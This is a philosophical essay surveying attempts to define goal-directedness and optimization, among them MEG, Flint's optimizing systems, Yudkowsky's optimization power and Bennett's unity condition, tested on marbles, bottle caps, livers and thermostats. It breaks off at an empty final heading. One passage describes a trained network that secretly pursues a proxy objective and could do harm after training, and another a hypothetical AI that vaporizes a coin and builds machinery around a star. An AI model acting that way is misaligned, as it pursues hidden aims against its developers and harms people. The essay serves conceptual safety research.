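Another way to keep the definition is to limit what a utility function may value. Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), compares preferences over states, which are snapshots of the world, with preferences over trajectories, which are whole histories. He imagines a traveller who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. If she cares only about states, her preferences are circular and she has spent $150 to end up where she started, but if she cares about trajectories, she may simply like round trips.

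Shah's construction relies on trajectories, so one might try to rule it out by allowing only goals about states. Ngo points out that this would exclude some ordinary goals. An author may want somebody to read her book every year for a thousand years, but no single state of the world is enough to tell whether this happened, because records can disappear or be false. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied to play only the last note while wrongly believing that he had played the rest.

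Even then, the restriction would exclude little. Any behaviour is consistent with being indifferent between all states. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, since she is older and remembers the trip. An observer can call her inconsistent only by deciding that these differences do not matter. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the essay's general argument.

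Defining utility over states instead of trajectories does not exclude the rock, because the restriction was meant to catch behaviour that goes round in circles, and a rock's behaviour is consistent. A utility function can assign 1 to every state in which the rock lies where it does and 0 to every other state, and the rock then maximizes that function at every moment.

A reader of Ngo's essay suggested treating histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish them. This rules out utility functions that favour the exact pattern of a robot's random twitches, since nobody cares about that pattern. But people do care where some stones lie, such as those that mark the edge of a field, so a function that rewards a boundary stone for staying put would still be allowed.

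Hoagy, a forum writer, proposes that a system pursues a goal only if its available actions affect its expected utility. This excludes a rock, which has no actions. The twitching robot is harder to exclude, because a utility function that rewards its exact twitches does depend on what it does. A definition excludes both only if it requires the system to influence the outcome and also bars goals that merely repeat the system's own actions.

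### How MEG compares a goal with chance

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, takes both conditions into account and uses pure chance as the rival description that a goal has to beat. The calculation starts from a causal model. In the example of the mouse in the grid, the position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and both influence whether the mouse gets the cheese. The calculation then uses a model of behaviour for each level of success, which MacDermott and colleagues call a maximum entropy policy.

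In symbols, with U for the candidate utility function and π for the system's actual policy,

MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π[ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here m stands for a maximum entropy policy, D for a decision, Pa_D for the things that directly influence that decision, and n_D for the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural.

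For a single decision with utilities of +1 and −1, the maximum entropy policies have a simple form. The model mouse moves towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how strongly the utility function guides it. When β is 0 the probability is 0.5, and as β grows it approaches 1. The table gives the gain over chance for some of these models, when the real mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time and when it always does.

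| Model's probability of moving towards the cheese | Gain for the 80% mouse | Gain for the mouse that always does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 1 | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

The best model of the 80% mouse has β = log 2, which gives the correct turn a probability of exactly 0.8. The score of 0.19 is calculated from this model's accuracy, 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A more confident model does worse because the mouse's occasional wrong turns lower its accuracy sharply. The best model of the mouse that never goes wrong is certain of the correct turn.

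A rock has only one option, which is to stay where it is. Even if we assume it chooses at random, the probability that it stays is 1, and every other model gives the same probability. Assuming that the rock has a goal therefore predicts its behavior perfectly, but no better than assuming random choice. Since log 1 is 0, the score is 0 − 0 = 0 for any utility function.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of MEG. The first is that rescaling the utility function, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. An older method of inferring goals from behaviour lacks this property if one simply inserts a utility function into it. Under that method, doubling the utilities for the mouse that always finds the cheese would improve the prediction score from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more interested in cheese. MEG avoids this because β adjusts to compensate.

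Second, the score lies between 0 and the sum of log n_D over all the decisions. It reaches the maximum when the system follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Ten decisions with two options each allow a score of up to 6.93, so a high score may partly reflect a long task. With one option per decision, the maximum is 0, so the stone can only score 0.

The third property is that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot influence. This is because every policy then achieves the same utility, so the only model left is the most random policy, which is to act purely at random and cannot do better than chance.

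MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid of 4 by 10 squares while wind pushed it towards a cliff. They then made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four squares along each of two edges. The best policies for the four versions scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, respectively. They interpret the overall fall as a sign that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, although the score rose slightly at the last step. If every square were a goal, wandering about would succeed as well as any plan, and the score would be 0.

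None of these properties rules out Shah's construction by itself. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards its own actions. A robot that always makes the same ten twitches, with one alternative available each time, would score 6.93 for the goal of making them, ten times as much as the perfect mouse. They therefore measure goals over variables that leave out the system's actions, such as the states of the grid. This works, but the person applying the measure has to choose the variables.

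### No cheese, a black hole and a stone

Rajcic and Søgaard test the measure on variations of the mouse example, including one where the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that pursues cheese. They object that any system would therefore count as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. This objection does not hold, because by the no-influence result every mouse in this grid scores 0 for getting cheese.

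Rajcic and Søgaard accept the result, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available in an empty grid, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues similarly treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than proof that there is none. But Rajcic and Søgaard set out to show that the measure is too permissive, and in this case it is too strict, because a hungry mouse that searches every corner of the grid gets the same 0 for seeking cheese as a stone does.

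In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the no-influence result applies depends on what it means to affect a utility function. The result concerns causal diagrams with no path from the decision to the utility. Someone could draw an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate, even though the fate never changes, and the result would then not apply as stated. The score would still be 0, because every policy earns the same utility and chance is again the only model.

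A finer description of the outcome can change the score. If the model has separate outcomes for falling in from the left and falling in from the right, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for the goal of falling in from the left. Whether the mouse seems goal-directed therefore depends on which outcomes the modeller lists, which is part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case against any objective measure of goals.

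They also replace the mouse with a stone and suppose that it wants cheese. The stone cannot move, so they say that random behaviour and optimal behaviour are the same for it, and they concede that the no-influence result may already cover the case. It does if the model gives the stone no options, but the formula doesn't require that. If someone lists "stay" and "leave" as the stone's options and chooses a utility function that favours its present position, then staying is the only optimal policy, and the stone scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. Leaving out the stone's actions would not help, because its position reveals which action it took.

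Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt's method, which compares what a system does with the best its abilities allow, could handle the stone and the black hole. On its own, that comparison seems to favour the stone, which always does as well as its abilities allow. The method must also compare the stone's behaviour with chance, and that comparison again depends on what options the stone has.

The model with two options does not fit a stone, because no process inside the stone selects staying over leaving. It moves only when something else moves it. A mouse's nervous system, by contrast, can send it left or right depending on where the smell comes from. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly require an agent to be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. Anyone who applies MEG to a stone has to judge whether it has options before calculating the score, and the score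 of 0 follows from judging that it has none.

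## Do rolling balls and bottle caps pursue goals?

A marble in a bowl is a stronger candidate for having a goal than a stone in a field, because it rolls to the bottom wherever it is released and rolls back if it is flicked up the side. A bottle cap also produces an outcome reliably, by keeping water in the bottle for as long as it stays on. Almost nobody thinks that the marble wants to be at the bottom or that the cap is trying to save the water, but it has proved difficult to explain why these objects lack goals without also denying goals to falcons and kidneys.

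### The marble in the bowl

In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers such as R. B. Braithwaite and Nagel tried to define goals by patterns of behaviour, without mentioning minds or purposes. Braithwaite's account relied on plasticity, such as a falcon's ability to reach its prey from anywhere in the field, and Nagel's also required persistence. Tugby defines persistence more exactly. A system only has to compensate for disturbances within a certain range, and a disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated for it.

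Biologists still rely on these two features. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which discusses how polarized light directs a beetle, follows Nagel in treating them as common to all goal-directed phenomena, and adds that goal-directedness doesn't require intention. Critics of Braithwaite and Nagel have asked how their accounts handle systems that never reach their goals. The marble raises the opposite problem, because it reaches its end state every time but seems to have no goal.

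Bedau argues that the marble and bowl together have both features. The marble can reach the bottom from any direction, and its movement adjusts when something deflects it. In a round bowl, gravity pulls a marble at an angle θ from the bottom back along the surface with a force of sin θ times its weight. This is about 17% of its weight at 10 degrees and half at 30 degrees, so a larger displacement meets a stronger correction. The definition of persistence requires only that compensating changes occur, so these changes count even if gravity makes them and the marble does nothing.

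Nagel admitted that his two conditions apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored", and thought that a concept covering all of these would be superfluous. One could instead say that the marble has a goal only if somebody takes an interest in where it ends up. Bedau rejects this because there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and because a person who cares about the marble does not give it a goal by caring.

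### Orthogonality

Nagel instead added a condition from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), that the variables governing the system must be "orthogonal", or independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any simultaneous value of the others. The marble fails this condition because its angle determines the force on it. At 30 degrees, for example, the law of gravity fixes the force at half the marble's weight. Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure", but its purpose is clear enough. Nagel thought that a process which follows so directly from a simple physical law should not count as goal-directed.

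His example of a system that does count is a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. When the governor is detached, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The two are connected only because of how someone built the machine, not by a law of nature.

Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tries several interpretations. If any two independent variables are enough, the definition excludes an idealized marble but includes a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. It also includes a marble in a bowl floating on a pond, because waves rock the bowl. Most real pendulums would also be included, since air resistance and other influences vary independently of gravity.

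A definition that requires two independent forces that restore the system to its goal excludes the rubber pendulum, but not the pendulum with a magnet underneath. If the definition also requires those forces to be coordinated, it excludes the kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood.

Perhaps whatever restores a system should be independent of whatever deflects it. This requirement would rule out the marble, but it would also rule out any goal-directed system that works properly. When an animal drinks a lot of water, for example, its kidneys have to remove a lot, so the correction depends on the disturbance.

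Nagel replied by ignoring any dependence that the system itself creates. The Watt governor then passes, because its arms and the engine's speed are independent once the machine is taken apart. Bedau points out that a bowl can be taken apart too, and without its sides, nothing returns the marble to the centre, however far it moves. The bowl therefore creates the dependence between deflection and correction just as the governor does, so the marble also passes.

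A last version requires the connection between deflection and correction to be complex and indirect. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet, and the temperature of the pendulum's chamber depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

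Orthogonality does not solve the problem. The versions that are clear enough to apply give wrong results. Nagel's repaired version, as Bedau reports it, allows variables to be dependent "because of their role in goal-directed processes". Without this exception, the marble meets the condition. But the exception makes the condition circular, because one must already know which processes are goal-directed to apply it.

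Nagel was unsure whether the distinction always has an objective basis. Patrick Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, notes that Nagel required only that no *known* law connect the variables. Suppes also quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalls that people once considered falling bodies and rising smoke goal-directed, because physics before Newton gave each kind of thing a natural place. People changed the classification when they learned more about the mechanism.

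### Value, energy and the start of an action

Bedau himself proposes that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything. He supports this with cases in which the physics is the same but the marble's behaviour has value. In one, a creature has an organ containing a marble-like object in a bowl-like cavity, and the creature keeps its balance as long as the object stays at the bottom. The object's behaviour is good for the creature, and Bedau thinks that it belongs to a goal-directed system. He thinks the same is true when people put a marble in a bowl on a table to check whether the table is stable.

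The beneficiary must have interests of its own. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the vortex in a draining bath, although the vortex would disappear without it. Bedau offers value only as a necessary condition, and adds that the value may be one a person merely believed in or intended.

The organ example shows that value affects how we describe the marble, but value may give the marble a function rather than a goal. The marble helps the creature achieve its goal of staying upright, as a stag's antlers help it fight. Bedau's proposal does exclude the loose marble, but it requires a theory of what is good for organisms before anyone can say what their goals are.

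Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, excludes the marble by interpreting a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system approaches from many starting points. A marble at the bottom of a bowl needs no energy to stay there, whereas an animal must keep taking in energy to maintain its body temperature. This criterion is simpler than orthogonality and agrees with intuition about both cases. The bath vortex is a problem for it, because the vortex also depends on a continual flow and can re-form after someone stirs the water.

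Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also treat goals as attractors, but as temporary ones that last for the duration of an action. On their account, something must start the action in relation to the goal, modify it along the way, and end it appropriately, either by registering success and moving on or by giving up. A marble in a bowl stops at the bottom because friction has used up its energy. It has no way to register that it has arrived, or to give up if someone glued it to the side.

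### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint does not try to exclude the ball. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he describes an optimizing system as one that can start in many configurations, called its basin of attraction, and moves towards a few, called its target configurations, despite perturbations. A configuration is an arrangement of everything in the system, including both the thing that optimizes and the thing it optimizes. Flint deliberately does not assume that the two can be separated.

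His introductory example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from an estimate x and repeatedly reduces (x² − 2)² by a small step:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

When the program's estimate is 1, its next estimate is 1.004. If someone interrupts the program and replaces the estimate with 3, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program still converges on 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

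Flint's claim that the starting estimate can be any number is not quite right. From −1 the program converges on −1.414, and from 100 the next estimate is about −3,899 and the estimates keep growing in magnitude without limit. The basin is therefore smaller than he suggests, but this doesn't undermine his definition, because he holds that every basin has an edge. He says that a system pushed over that edge "dies".

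Optimizing systems can differ in three ways.

- **Robustness** is the number of ways in which one can disturb a system, and how severely, without changing where it ends up.
- **Duality** is the extent to which one can separate the part that optimizes from the part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality.
- **Retargetability** is the possibility of giving the system a different target by a microscopic change. A few altered memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else.

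Flint applies the definition to a range of systems.

| System | Optimizing system? | Flint's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It reaches the bottom despite changes to its position or speed |
| Ball in a valley with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Yes, more strongly | The robot can also lift the ball over a barrier |
| People building a house | Yes | They replace walls that someone removes at night |
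| Moving billiard balls | No | Moving one ball changes where they all come to rest |
| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push it stays in its new orbit |
| Tree | Yes | It grows towards its full size even after losing branches |
| The whole universe | No, or extremely weakly | Almost all possible configurations are already in the target set |

The ball and the robot are at two points on a continuous scale. The ball keeps rolling downhill after a push, but a barrier would stop it, and so would changing it into a cube. Adding the robot makes the system more robust in most respects but more fragile in one, because an error in a single memory cell could disable the robot or reverse its goal so that it carried the ball to the top, whereas no change that small would send an ordinary ball uphill.

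A tree is highly robust, since it can sprout again after someone cuts through its trunk. However, it has no duality, because no separate part of it does the optimizing. Its DNA doesn't qualify, since DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and nearly every cell has a copy. Making the tree grow leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once. Flint therefore classifies the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent.

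Flint treats the satellite inconsistently. Later in the essay he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into. In the usual mathematical sense, a limit cycle of this kind draws nearby paths back to itself, but Flint has already said that the satellite does not return to its old orbit. The verdict in the table is correct.

Flint is defining a broader concept than goal-directedness, so counting the ball is less objectionable for him than it would have been for Nagel. But this leaves open what must be added to an optimizing system to give it a goal, as a critical review posted with *The ground of optimization* complains. The reviewer observes that the clause about perturbations is redundant, since a system that is still inside the basin after a perturbation will reach the target anyway, and that without this clause the definition is just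 the ordinary concept of an attractor. On this definition, bacteria optimize for infection and global warming optimizes for higher temperatures.

The reviewer suggests that agency is optimization plus learning, so an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. This separates the robot from the ball rather well, because a clever robot in an unfamiliar valley could find out where the barriers were, while the ball can only follow the slope it is on. The definition may be too strict as a condition for having a goal, since it would exclude an insect that flies towards light by a fixed reflex.

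### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan published two counterexamples to a different kind of definition, under which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective is achieved much better than it would be if the system did not exist or acted randomly. By this definition, the cap on a water bottle seems to be optimizing for water in the bottle, because without it the water would evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. Filan thought the cap was only a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay in. He credited the example to another researcher, Abram Demski.

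His other example was his own liver. If it stopped working, he would die and stop earning money. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything his liver could do to make him much richer. By the definition, then, his liver is very good at optimizing his bank balance.

Someone who trains a neural network to get a high reward may unknowingly produce a network that itself searches for actions that score well on a measure other than the reward. If that measure matched the reward only during training, the network could do harm afterwards. Filan therefore wanted a definition that would let people detect such a search by examining the algorithm before running it.

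The best-known definition that he had in mind comes from Yudkowsky, who proposed in *Optimization* (2008) to measure optimization by how small a target a process hits. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, according to the preferences of the process, and compares them with all possible outcomes:

optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

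The result is in bits. A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has about 20 bits of power. In a smaller example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. If the outcomes are not equally likely, one can use the probability of doing at least this well without the process, instead of counting outcomes.

The score Yudkowsky developed in *Measuring Optimization Power* depends on how unlikely an outcome was, and very little on what produced it. Suppose an open bottle in a rucksack would still be full after a day's walk only once in 1,024 times. A cap that kept it full would score 10 bits. One reader described an AI whose only aim is that a certain coin should not land heads. It vaporizes the coin, then builds machinery around a star to keep checking that it has succeeded. It scores at most about 1 bit, because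 the coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway.

Besides counting bits, Yudkowsky required in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that an optimizer have no better description that avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. This requirement excludes the cap, because "a rigid object that fits the neck of the bottle" is a simple description and predicts everything the cap does. It also excludes the marble, which we can describe as rolling downhill and losing energy to friction.

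Filan accepted that the cap fails Yudkowsky's requirement, but he was uncomfortable with the reason. He thought some systems should count as optimizers even though they pursue an objective imperfectly, in complicated ways that anyone with the source code can predict. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his requirement also depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict human brains as if they were machinery, and would not need to describe people as optimizing anything.

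The liver was meant to be a case that the requirement does not rule out, because a full mechanical description of its complicated chemistry would be very long, while "it does whatever raises the bank balance" is short. Filan thought it was still more accurate to say that the liver breaks down waste products and makes proteins, even if this described its behaviour less precisely.

The description in terms of money is a poor one, though, because we can use it to predict what the liver does only if we already know which chemical changes keep its owner alive and able to work. It also fails in unusual circumstances. If an employer offered a large bonus to anyone with a high level of ammonia in the blood, the liver would still remove ammonia, and its owner would lose the bonus. Yudkowsky's requirement can therefore exclude the liver if the goal has to predict what the system would do in changed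 circumstances. Counting bits in the actual circumstances cannot exclude it, because the count compares a working liver only with a missing or random one.

### Replies to Filan

Some readers replied that the cap and the liver at least come from optimizers. A manufacturer designed the cap to hold water in, and natural selection produced the liver. One of these readers proposed keeping the rejected definition but changing what it defines. Under this proposal, if an objective is achieved much better because a system exists, the system is downstream of an optimizer for that objective but need not be an optimizer itself.

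Filan answered that this still gives the wrong result. There would be far fewer Holiday Inns if the earth had no crust, but nothing that was optimizing for hotels produced the crust. Similarly, nothing that was optimizing for his income produced his liver. The reply works for the cap because people made it for the outcome it secures. To extend the reply to other cases, one would have to establish what the maker was aiming at, which requires a definition of aiming.

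Another reader suggested calling the liver an optimizer for health rather than income, because it affects its owner's income through his health. This reasoning needs a limit, because we could repeat it at each earlier step until the liver was only an optimizer for its own immediate chemical effects. The reader proposed penalizing complicated descriptions, but noticed that the penalty might depend on who is describing the liver. Most people would find "it keeps him healthy" the simplest description, while a doctor may find the chemistry nearly as simple and much more informative.

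A more promising reply compares the ordinary cap with a superintelligent one that has mechanical arms and the means to manufacture whatever it needs. The superintelligent cap would resist being unscrewed and might make a replacement if someone broke it. The two caps produce the same result on a quiet shelf, but the superintelligent one can cope with many more circumstances, including an opponent trying to remove it. This is persistence again, and it explains why the score of 10 bits was misleading, since that score covered only one set of circumstances. However, on this account the ordinary cap is a very weak optimizer rather than a different kind of thing, because its tight thread survives some knocks.

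A third suggestion does treat optimization as different in kind. It requires a system to detect the state of its objective, to have at least two ways of affecting it, and to link what it detects to what it does so that the objective tends to improve. The cap detects nothing and can do only one thing, so it fails for much the same reason as the stone with no options. The liver could be optimizing the blood, whose state it detects, but not the bank account. The marble also fails, unless someone treats the slope under it as information and each direction as an option.

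Flint judges both examples in *The ground of optimization*. The bottle's basin of attraction and its target set both consist of the configurations in which all the water is inside, so the water does not move from a larger set into a smaller one. If a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. A rock on a beach is similar, since its molecules stay attached to one another but did not converge from anywhere.

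A reader objected that this would exclude an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position, and which stops caring once something disturbs the pieces, because its basin and target would also be the same. Flint's definition can probably handle this case if the configurations include the rest of the room. The AI might move the room from a configuration in which a cat is about to jump on the board to one in which the cat is shut outside, whereas an ordinary bottle cap does nothing to prevent a disturbance.

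Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer. A person who earns money forms an optimizing system together with the economy, and the liver is necessary to that system. But he thinks asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting".

Filan replied that Flint had misunderstood him. He thought a liver clearly is an optimizer, because it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body stable, and he had only denied that it optimizes its owner's income. Flint's own definition can express this distinction. A liver and the blood it filters tend to return to a normal composition after a disturbance, but a system made up of a liver and a bank account does not return to a high balance after a theft unless the rest of the person goes back to work.

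### Which configurations to count

Flint's verdicts depend on how one describes the system. He excludes the billiard balls because a disturbance changes where each ball comes to rest. But if the target set includes every arrangement in which the balls are still, a billiard table with friction meets his definition, because the balls eventually stop no matter where they start, even if someone moves one of them. The bottle also meets it if the configurations include the water's motion, because shaken water settles at the bottom.

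One reader showed that someone could exploit this by giving any system extra variables that return to zero at every step. Each variable with two possible values doubles the size of the basin without changing the target set, so with enough of them any system counts as an extremely powerful optimizer.

Flint partly answers this by insisting on describing the physical system and not an abstract model of it, which rules out imaginary variables. It does not rule out a real computer that sets 1,000 memory cells to zero every second, taking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible memory arrangements to one and correcting any change someone makes. The reader suggested choosing the simplest set of configurations, but doubted that two observers would always agree on which was simplest. Applying MEG involves a similar choice of variables.

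Physics makes some such choice unavoidable. In an isolated system under the known laws of mechanics, two different microscopic states never become the same state, so a large set of complete states cannot shrink into a small one. A marble's many possible starting states seem to shrink into a few only because we leave out the heat it gives to the bowl and the air. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research group's wiki, discusses a related problem with ergodic systems, whose paths eventually spread out over all the available states. It concludes that optimization can be a temporary property of a path. Flint similarly allows that one might judge a system only up to a certain time, since every tree and computer eventually decays.

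### Later work on defining optimization

Researchers have since tried to improve the measure in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the outcomes. The second-best of three outcomes therefore gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Using a utility function would correct this, but multiplying all the utilities by the same number should not change the score. One proposal meets that condition by measuring each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome. Adding a terrible outcome to the list then changes the scores, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

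John Wentworth, another AI researcher, showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a code based on that utility. This also gives a measure in bits, but doubling the utilities doubles the measure. A follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), formally stated the requirements for such a measure and proved that no measure can satisfy all of them. It also described a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that relaxes one requirement.

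In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argued that most of the difficulty lies in deciding what would have happened by default. The bottle cap, for example, scored 10 bits compared with no cap, but it would score almost nothing compared with a random stopper that fits the bottle, since nearly all of those would hold the water. Another reader objected to any measure that falls as the observer learns more about how a system works. The reply was that the measure compares the outcome with what one would expect if no optimizer were present, so learning about an optimizer makes its success less surprising without reducing its score.

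*Defining optimization* reports that there is still no accepted formal definition. On the marble, it says that attractors do represent optimizers, though boring ones, and that agents are the more interesting class. It still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case, because such a small change to a bottle can greatly reduce the number of places the water might end up.

Filan later reviewed his own post and still endorsed it. He wrote that it expresses the view, which shapes his research, that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He had hoped for a definition that would let someone tell whether a system is an optimizer by inspecting it, and as far as he knew, nobody had produced one. Flint's definition does not do this either, because it depends on where a system would go and not on what is inside it.

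## Does a thermostat have a goal?

Unlike a bottle cap, a thermostat detects the temperature of the room and responds to it. The simplest kind needs no electronics. It contains two thin strips of different metals, welded together, which bend as they warm because the metals expand by different amounts. The strips trip a switch when they reach a certain curvature. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a thermostat that turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. This keeps the house between those temperatures in most weather, and turning a dial changes the target.

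The difficulty is that "below 70, heat; above 74, cool" describes everything the thermostat does, and this rule doesn't mention a goal.

McGregor and colleagues list Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook among the works that count even simple feedback systems as agents, and the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas among those who reply that a thermostat only behaves as if it were one. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a thermostat as a standard example of the simplest class of agent, which reacts to its present input. A "goal-based" agent, such as a robot taxi that compares routes, uses a model of its surroundings to evaluate possible actions. A thermostat can therefore be an agent in the textbook sense without being goal-based. Ferreira does not call a thermostat an agent at all, but a "delegated system", because it has a set point and little else.

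John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was more willing to attribute beliefs and wants to machines. He held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that this is sometimes correct, if done conservatively. When the philosopher John Searle asked what his thermostat believed, McCarthy said it had three beliefs: that it was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Searle called this his favourite exaggerated claim about computers, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

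### Dennett's richer thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) counts the thermostat as an intentional system but wants to exclude the lectern in his lecture hall. One could take the intentional stance towards the lectern by treating it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. The intentional stance therefore adds no predictive power for the lectern, whereas it helps someone who knows nothing about a thermostat's wiring predict when the boiler will switch off.

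Dennett argues that the thermostat still seems a poor candidate because its internal states are about almost nothing. He would grant it half a dozen beliefs, including that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same mechanism, attached to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So all we can really attribute to it is a desire for some A to be more F and a belief that doing K will bring this about.

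He then imagines adding to the thermostat's links with the world:

- an eye that can recognize people huddling and shivering;
- an ear, so that someone can tell it how cold the room is;
- enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold;
- the ability to choose a fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. Nobody could attach the final version to a train to control its speed. If someone moved it, its senses would register the new surroundings and its internal states would change in response. Eventually its states fit practically only one environment, and at that point, Dennett says, we describe it as having beliefs about heat and about this very room. He finds "no magic moment" in the transition from the simple device to one that really represents the world. The device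 differs from a person in degree, though enormously.

The thought experiment explains well why the enriched device has the goal of keeping a room warm, while the simple one has that goal only loosely. It is weaker evidence that the simple device has any goal at all, since a gradual series of steps can start with a device that has none.

### Bennett's single mechanism

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that a thermostat has no goal. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he considers one that keeps a room close to 68°F by closing its switch at 66°F and opening it at 70°F. This mechanism explains everything that the goal of 68°F was supposed to explain, so Bennett rejects the goal-based explanation as false. His "unity condition" says that a system pursues a goal only if a single goal-based explanation covers some class of its behaviour and no single mechanical explanation covers that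 class.

He reasons that chemistry explains each of an animal's movements more deeply and precisely than its wants do, so people need a justification for mentioning wants. They have one because wants group together events that chemical explanations would leave separate. An animal hunting rabbits may run, dig, swim or keep still, in response to various sights, smells and sounds. On all these occasions, the animal has evidence that something it can do will get it food. Someone who sees this can predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow", which they could not predict from any single mechanism.

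Animals can also fail Bennett's test for having a goal. A chameleon that flicks out its tongue seems to be trying to catch a fly, but if one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the direction of the tongue, Bennett expects thoughtful people to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still want them. Bennett answers that such a creature passes his test if many different kinds of clue trigger the same movement. But if the trigger is always the same kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuition that the creature has a goal.

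Bennett's argument shows that we don't need the goal of 68 degrees to explain the thermostat's behaviour, but the thermostat could still have that goal. McGregor and colleagues regard mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not as competing hypotheses. To conclude that the thermostat doesn't have the goal, Bennett needs his further assumption that beliefs and desires "are nothing if they are not explanatory". Someone who thinks a goal is just a pattern in behaviour need not accept that assumption.

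### A thermostat with several means

Bennett's principle gives a different result for a more capable device. Suppose a thermostat controls a boiler, an electric heater, the blinds and the windows. If its only sensor is an indoor thermometer, it can only match equipment to temperatures, for example by running the boiler at 66 degrees and adding the heater at 62. If the reading is the same on two days, it cannot open the blinds on one and use the boiler on the other, and be correct both times. Bennett says that such well-chosen variety with no difference in the input "would be magic".

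To choose well, the thermostat needs a light meter, an outdoor thermometer and a signal that reports boiler faults. It could then open the blinds on a cold, sunny morning, open the windows when the air outside is warmer, and turn on the electric heater when the boiler fails. These situations share no single kind of sensor reading, only evidence that one of the thermostat's available actions will warm the room. The thermostat therefore passes the unity condition, at least to a modest degree.

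A single chip could run all of this and still count as several mechanisms for Bennett, because he counts distinct connections between inputs and outputs, and two mechanisms can share most of their parts. He also requires that the mechanisms serve the same end for a reason, not by coincidence, since otherwise seeing three of them would give no grounds to expect a fourth. In animals, the reason can be evolution or learning. Bennett also accepts a designer who included the mechanisms for the sake of the goal, and a thermostat has such a designer.

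This result is plausible, but whether the device has a goal then depends on how one counts its connections. A simpler version might have two sensors and two heaters, and Bennett doesn't say how many connections a device needs to have a goal. He calls intermediate cases "permissible but not very good".

### Agents and devices

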